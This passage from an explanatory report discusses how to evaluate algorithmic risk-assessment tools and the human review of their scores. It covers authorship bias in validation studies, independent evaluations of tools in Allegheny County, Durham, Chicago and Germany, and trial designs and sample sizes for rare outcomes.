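| Both | 40 of 50 | 80% | ±11 points | ±5 points |

A fall from 84% to 76% between two months could easily be due to chance. The margin of error also doesn't account for planted cases being easier than real ones, or for a few weak reviewers making many of the mistakes.

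The planted cases with correct scores complete the picture. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts results into four groups, which here might look like this:

| | Score was wrong (50) | Score was right (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reached the right result | 40 (corrective override) | 45 (correct adherence) |
| Reviewers reached the wrong result | 10 (detrimental adherence) | 5 (detrimental override) |

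Because reviewers rated each case before they saw the score, the organisation can also distinguish errors caused by deferring to the score from errors reviewers made on their own. Two reviewers read each of the 50 planted errors, giving 100 readings. Suppose the first rating was right in 82 readings, and in 9 of those the reviewer then switched to the wrong score. Reviewers would have given up 11% of their right answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calculates over-reliance in much the same way, by counting how often people who at first disagreed with wrong advice switched to it.

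The unflagged cases need a separate calculation. If the team confirms 4 real threats among the 200 sampled cases, the best estimate is that the 4,000 cases just below the threshold contain 80, as many as the whole flagged queue. With only 4 found, the true number could be from about 20 to 200. After six months at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 50 to 120 a month. These estimates are too low if the reviewers missed some of the threats in the sample.

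A school team that sees ten cases a year has too few to calculate any of this from its own work, but it could still rate cases before seeing the algorithm's score and share a set of planted cases with other schools.

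## How independent academic evaluation is designed

An organisation that plants test cases and calculates its own error rate still chooses the cases and the measure, and decides whether outsiders see the result. Independent evaluators neither built the tool nor answer to its users. There is some evidence that this independence changes the results.

### Do designers get better results with their own tools?

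Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, pooled 83 studies of nine widely used risk tools, covering 30,165 people. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool rated someone who later offended as moderate or high risk, divided by the same odds for someone who did not. A tool that does no better than chance scores 1. Studies co-written by a designer of the tool averaged 6.22, and the other studies averaged 3.08.

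Doubling the odds ratio does not double a tool's accuracy. Suppose a tool rates half of the people who never offend as moderate or high risk. With the designers' odds ratio of 6.22, it would give the same rating to about 86% of those who do offend and miss about 14 in 100. With the independent evaluators' odds ratio of 3.08, it would give that rating to about 75% and miss about 25 in 100.

Designers can get this result without cheating, because they know the tool well and so may train raters better and keep them to the manual. If so, the tool does predict better in their studies, and an agency with ordinary training should expect the lower figure from independent studies. Designers may also leave disappointing results unpublished, or test the tool mainly for the purpose they built it for. Several of these tools are meant to predict violent offences, and designers counted only those offences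 in nine of their 12 samples, while independent researchers did so in 39 of 92.

The size of the effect is uncertain because 12 is a small number of samples. The gap was no longer statistically clear when Singh and colleagues grouped moderate ratings with low ones, or when they counted a tool's translators as designers. The comparison also mixes different tools. For example, 21 of the independent samples, but none of the designers', used a psychopathy checklist that was designed to measure personality. There were too few studies to compare designers with outsiders on the same tool.

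Singh and colleagues describe three earlier reviews that disagreed on whether designers reported better results. One found that they did. The other two found no difference, but the designers of two of the tools wrote one of these reviews, and a student supervised by designers of other tools wrote the other. Both may still be right, but readers would want to know who wrote them. None of the 25 studies by designers or translators disclosed the conflict of interest, although 6 of the 16 journals involved asked authors to disclose such conflicts.

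A designer's accuracy figures are therefore worth reading, but an agency should probably expect somewhat worse results.

### What makes an evaluator independent

Four conditions matter most:

- Funding. The evaluator's pay should not depend on the result. An agency can pay for a fair test if it fixes the contract in advance, but it is better if somebody else pays.
- Data access. The evaluator needs records of every case, including the ones reviewers dismissed, and not a selection that the agency has made.
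- The right to publish. The agency may check a draft for mistakes and personal details, but it should not be able to block or indefinitely delay the report.
- No stake in the tool. The evaluator should not have built it, sell it, or work for the agency that uses it. Someone who is developing a rival tool has a stake too.

These conditions can conflict. Eticas took no money from Spain's Interior Ministry for its audit of VioGén and could publish what it liked, but it had no access to the ratings. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a study of British criminal justice, found that even the information that agencies release is often not detailed enough for a satisfactory evaluation. An evaluator who works under contract usually gets far more data, but has to keep a client satisfied.

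The arrangements behind four well-known tools differ a good deal.

| Tool | Who built it | Who evaluated it | Who paid | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | A team led from Auckland University of Technology | Stanford researchers | The county and several foundations | The county |
| HART, Durham | A Cambridge criminologist with Durham police | A Durham police manager, and later the criminologist | A charity funded the tool | Cambridge, as a master's thesis |
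| Strategic Subject List, Chicago | Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology with Chicago police | RAND | The US National Institute of Justice | An academic journal |
| RADAR-iTE, Germany | Federal police with the University of Konstanz | Mostly people who worked on it | The German government | The police and the researchers |

### Stanford's evaluation in Allegheny County

Allegheny County held an open competition to find an evaluator for its child abuse hotline tool, separate from the one that chose the developers. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), the same group of foundations helped pay for both the tool and its evaluation. The county expected the results in 2017 but published them in 2019.

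Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported before the county had the tool with about 34,000 reported afterwards. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if no one reported the child again in that time.

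| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate decisions to investigate | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Accurate decisions not to investigate | 85.0% | 84.3% |

After adjusting for differences between the two groups of families, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated that staff correctly investigated about 24 more children a month. They also estimated that staff wrongly left out about 11 more, though that figure could be due to chance. They called this a "modest positive effect on some screening outcomes".

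The accuracy of decisions to investigate jumped by about 10 percentage points when the tool arrived, then fell by about half a point a month, a pattern the averages do not show. Staff may have paid less attention to the score as the novelty wore off, but the study could not test this.

A particular strength of the evaluation was that the investigators who decided on further action never saw the score, so they could not simply have been agreeing with it. Its main weakness was that the county changed other rules at the same time. For example, it stopped requiring a home visit for every report involving a child aged four to six. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from that of such changes.

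The county's own summary, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), was more favorable than the report. It said the tool had reduced racial disparities in case openings. Among the white children whom staff chose to investigate, the share of accurate decisions rose from 39% to 46%. Among Black children it stayed at 47%. The gap closed, but almost all of the improvement was for white children. Stanford concluded that the tool made no large or consistent difference between racial groups. An evaluator who can publish separately is better able to correct a client's summary.

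By then the county was already replacing the version that Stanford had tested. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) evaluated the new version, again comparing it with the period before the county had any tool. More than three years separated the two periods, and the later one included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

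To deal with this, they added a comparison group of more serious reports, which the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. The share of children removed from home within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points among those whom staff chose to investigate, and by 1.5 points in the comparison group. If the pandemic and other general changes affected both groups equally, only about 1.2 points of the drop can be attributed to the tool and the policy changes that came with it.

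The researchers could not fully analyze removals from home among children whom staff had decided not to investigate, because fewer than 1% of those children were later removed. These removals are the most likely to reveal children whom the staff and the tool had missed.

The county has kept the tool. It is hard to credit either evaluation with a particular change because the county was already moving to the new version when the first report came out.

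### HART and two meanings of "independent"

Durham police in northern England used HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, on people they had arrested. It forecast whether, within two years, each person would commit a serious offence (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate) or none (low). Geoffrey Barnes, a Cambridge criminologist, built it with the force. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* names the Monument Trust, a charity, as the funder.

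Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested HART on 14,882 arrests from 2013 that Barnes had not used to build it. HART forecast the risk correctly for 62.8% of them, compared with 68.5% of the arrests it was built on. Forecasting moderate risk for everyone would have been correct 48% of the time.

Serious offences followed 1,765 of the arrests. HART had forecast high risk in 931 of these cases, moderate in 726 and low in 108. It therefore identified 53% of them as high risk, down from 73% in the original data. Urwin put more emphasis on the low-risk forecasts, about 2% of which preceded a serious offence. That is a useful result, since the overall rate was 12%, but it doesn't show how many dangerous people HART rated as moderate.

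Urwin was a manager at Durham police and wrote the study as a master's thesis, with Barnes as supervisor. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), including Urwin and Barnes, called it an "independent validation study" in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*. The data were independent because they came from a different year, but many readers would take "independent" to mean that outsiders had done the work, which they had not. Urwin reported the fall in accuracy plainly, so there is no particular reason to distrust the figures.

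Durham also ran a sensible comparison in which custody officers recorded their own forecasts without seeing HART's. In early results, officers and HART agreed only 55.5% of the time, and officers chose moderate risk in 61.4% of cases. In Barnes's preliminary results after two years of follow-up, HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2% (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*).

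Thompson's article also reports that HART identified 89.8% of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence, which is hard to reconcile with the 53% in Urwin's thesis. The two figures may measure different things, which is why a full report matters, but the full study had not yet appeared in January 2022.

None of this shows whether officers would have made better decisions if they had seen HART's forecasts. The force planned to test this by showing officers the forecast in a random selection of cases, according to the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions*, but no results seem to have been made public.

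Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. According to Thompson, it did so because of the work needed to keep the model up to date and meet ethical and legal requirements, so apparently not because of the modest test results. Fair Trials, a campaign group that wants to ban such tools, reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* that the force used HART on more than 12,000 people between 2016 and 2021.

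### Chicago and RADAR-iTE

The evaluation of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of being involved in gun violence, comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, funded both the pilot and its evaluation by RAND, a research organisation. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood published the results in 2016 as *Predictions Put into Practice*.

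"Predictions Put into Practice" compared 426 people on the Chicago police's 2013 list of people thought to be at high risk of gun violence with similar people who were not on it. Being on the list made no detectable difference to whether someone became the victim of a shooting, but people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and some officers may have treated the list as a source of suspects.

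The study therefore tested the list together with how officers used it. Even a perfect ranking would have protected nobody if officers did nothing useful with the names. RAND's independence made its findings credible, but RAND could not make the police act on them. The police replied that RAND had studied an early version they had since replaced, and they kept using later versions until November 2019.

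RADAR-iTE is much closer to threat assessment than the other three tools. German police use it to assess people they already suspect might carry out an Islamist attack. An officer answers a fixed list of questions about the person's behaviour and circumstances, and set rules turn the answers into a risk level. The Federal Criminal Police Office developed it with forensic psychologists at the University of Konstanz and introduced it in 2017. They later revised it and reduced its three risk levels to two.

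The main published accounts of RADAR-iTE come from people who helped develop it. If the authorship effect applies here, outsiders would probably find it somewhat less accurate than its developers did. An outside test would be difficult because few of the people on file ever attack anyone, the police watch the highest-rated ones closely, and the files contain secret intelligence. A security-cleared university team could work inside the police's own system and publish only totals, provided the police agreed beforehand that they could not veto the report.

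### A strong trial with links to the developers

Grimon and Mills's trial of a screening tool in Colorado used a much stronger design than any of these four evaluations, but it was not fully independent. It belongs to a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the Colorado tool, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Both also worked on the Allegheny County tool.

Several safeguards limited what the developers could influence. A Princeton research centre provided funding, the researchers registered their plans in advance, and the main results came from hospital records that the child protection agency did not control. Random assignment also made it harder to choose a flattering comparison. These safeguards make the trial more trustworthy than a before-and-after study by outsiders, although a repeat by people with no connection to the tool would be better still.

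Grimon and Mills also write that the tool has "favorable and independent support from the scientific community". They cite the 2019 Stanford evaluation, which found modest effects from an earlier tool in a different county.

### Which design answers which question

Evaluators have to match a study's design to the question it is meant to answer. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a tool can be more accurate than judges and still have little effect if the judges ignore it, so a study of its accuracy cannot show whether it improves their decisions.

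| Design | Question it can answer | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past data | Does the tool predict? | Outcomes may be missing for people the agency detained | HART |
| Before-and-after comparison | Did results change when the tool arrived? | Other things changed too | Allegheny County |
| Random assignment of cases to reviewers | Do some reviewers decide better than others? | It reveals little about cases that every reviewer treats alike | Bail judges |
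| Randomised trial of showing the score | Does the score improve reviewers' decisions? | Reviewers may carry over what they learn from the scores to other cases | Colorado, and the Public Safety Assessment |
| Randomised trial of the review step | Does one kind of review work better than another, or than none? | It can be unethical to leave review out | Apparently none in threat assessment |

Organisations that defend their human checks often cite studies that were not designed to measure what those checks add. A study like Urwin's can show that a tool predicts outcomes, but it includes no reviewers. A trial that hides the score from some reviewers can show what the software adds to review, but every case is still reviewed. To measure what review adds, an evaluator has to vary the review itself.

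### A trial of the review step

To test its human review, an organisation can skip the review for a random half of the people its software flags, provided that a flag leads only to an offer of counselling. Skipping it would be irresponsible when the consequences are more serious, such as a visit from the police, but the organisation can then compare two kinds of review, such as a single reviewer and a team.

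The obvious way is to send half of the cases to each. This wastes most of the cases, because the reviewer and the team will usually reach the same decision. A more efficient trial would work like this:

1. The reviewer and the team both assess every case without seeing each other's decision.
2. If they agree, the organisation does what they recommend.
3. If they disagree, a random number determines whose decision it follows. The trial excludes emergencies.
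4. Six months later, someone who does not know whose decision the organisation followed records what happened.

Suppose the outcome is a new report of threatening behaviour, which follows 20% of cases when the single reviewer decides and 18% when the team does. The reviewer and the team disagree in one case in ten, and in those cases the rates are 60% and 40%. Detecting the difference would take about 12,000 cases if all of them were split between the reviewer and the team, but only about 190 if just the disagreements were split, and that many disagreements would arise in about 1,900 cases.

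With this design, every case needs both kinds of review, and some people will object to leaving any decision about a possible threat to chance. Choosing at random is easier to defend here than anywhere else, though, because competent people disagree about these cases and nobody knows who is usually right. It also lets the organisation learn whether it should follow the team, which it could never find out by always doing so.

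### When attacks are too rare to count

A new report of threatening behaviour is a fairly common outcome. An attack is not. Evaluators usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false finding if there is none. If the outcome follows a share *p*₁ of cases under one procedure and *p*₂ under the other, the number of cases each group needs is roughly:

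*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Fall to detect | Cases in each group | Events expected in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 1% | about 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| From 0.02% to 0.01% | about 235,000 | 47 and 24 |

To show that a new procedure halves the number of attacks, evaluators have to observe about 70 attacks, however rare attacks are. If attacks are rarer, evaluators need more cases and have to wait longer. An organisation that reviews 1,000 flags a month would need 39 years to collect the 470,000 cases in the second row. If the procedure prevented only a fifth of attacks, each group would need about 1.8 million cases.

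Even these figures are too low if the evaluator assigns reviewers, rather than cases, to the two groups. An organisation testing a training course has to do this, because a trained reviewer cannot set the training aside for some cases. Cases reviewed by the same person tend to turn out alike, so each adds less information. The evaluator therefore multiplies the required number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between one reviewer's cases. With 250 cases per reviewer and a correlation of only 0.01, the 2,300 cases become about 8,000, or 32 reviewers in each group. In Allegheny County, only 11 call screeners had handled at least 350 reports both before and after the tool was introduced, and Stanford's evaluators could not reliably tell whether it had made their decisions more consistent.

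#### What evaluators count instead

Evaluators usually count a more common outcome instead. Stanford used repeat reports, Grimon and Mills used hospital admissions, and Singh and colleagues used the most frequent outcome when a study reported several. This makes a study feasible, but a procedure that reduces repeat reports may not reduce murders. Repeat reports also depend on who is watching the family, so a child with an alert teacher may be reported twice while a child in greater danger is never reported.

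Evaluators can also ask outside experts to review a sample of files without seeing the score or the original decision. This takes weeks rather than years, and it can cover dismissed cases as well as referred ones. But it measures whether the original reviewers agree with other experts, who may make the same mistakes.

A third option is to start from attacks that have already happened. An evaluator could collect the files of 50 people who went on to attack someone and 200 who did not, remove everything written after a certain date, and see which ones reviewers would refer. Because the attacks can come from many places and years, the evaluator does not have to wait for new ones. But reviewers who know they are in a study will be more alert than usual, and one file in five belongs to an attacker, a far higher share than they would see at work. The sample also leaves out anybody whose attack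 was prevented, so the results don't count a review procedure's successes. Planting errors in a real queue is a similar method that at least tests reviewers under ordinary conditions.

Organisations could instead pool their cases. Ten of them, each reviewing 1,000 flags a month, could collect 470,000 cases in about four years. They would have to agree on what counts as an attack, share results with one evaluator, and keep their software and review rules fixed throughout. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because Chicago and Allegheny County had both adopted new versions of their tools by the time the first evaluations came out.
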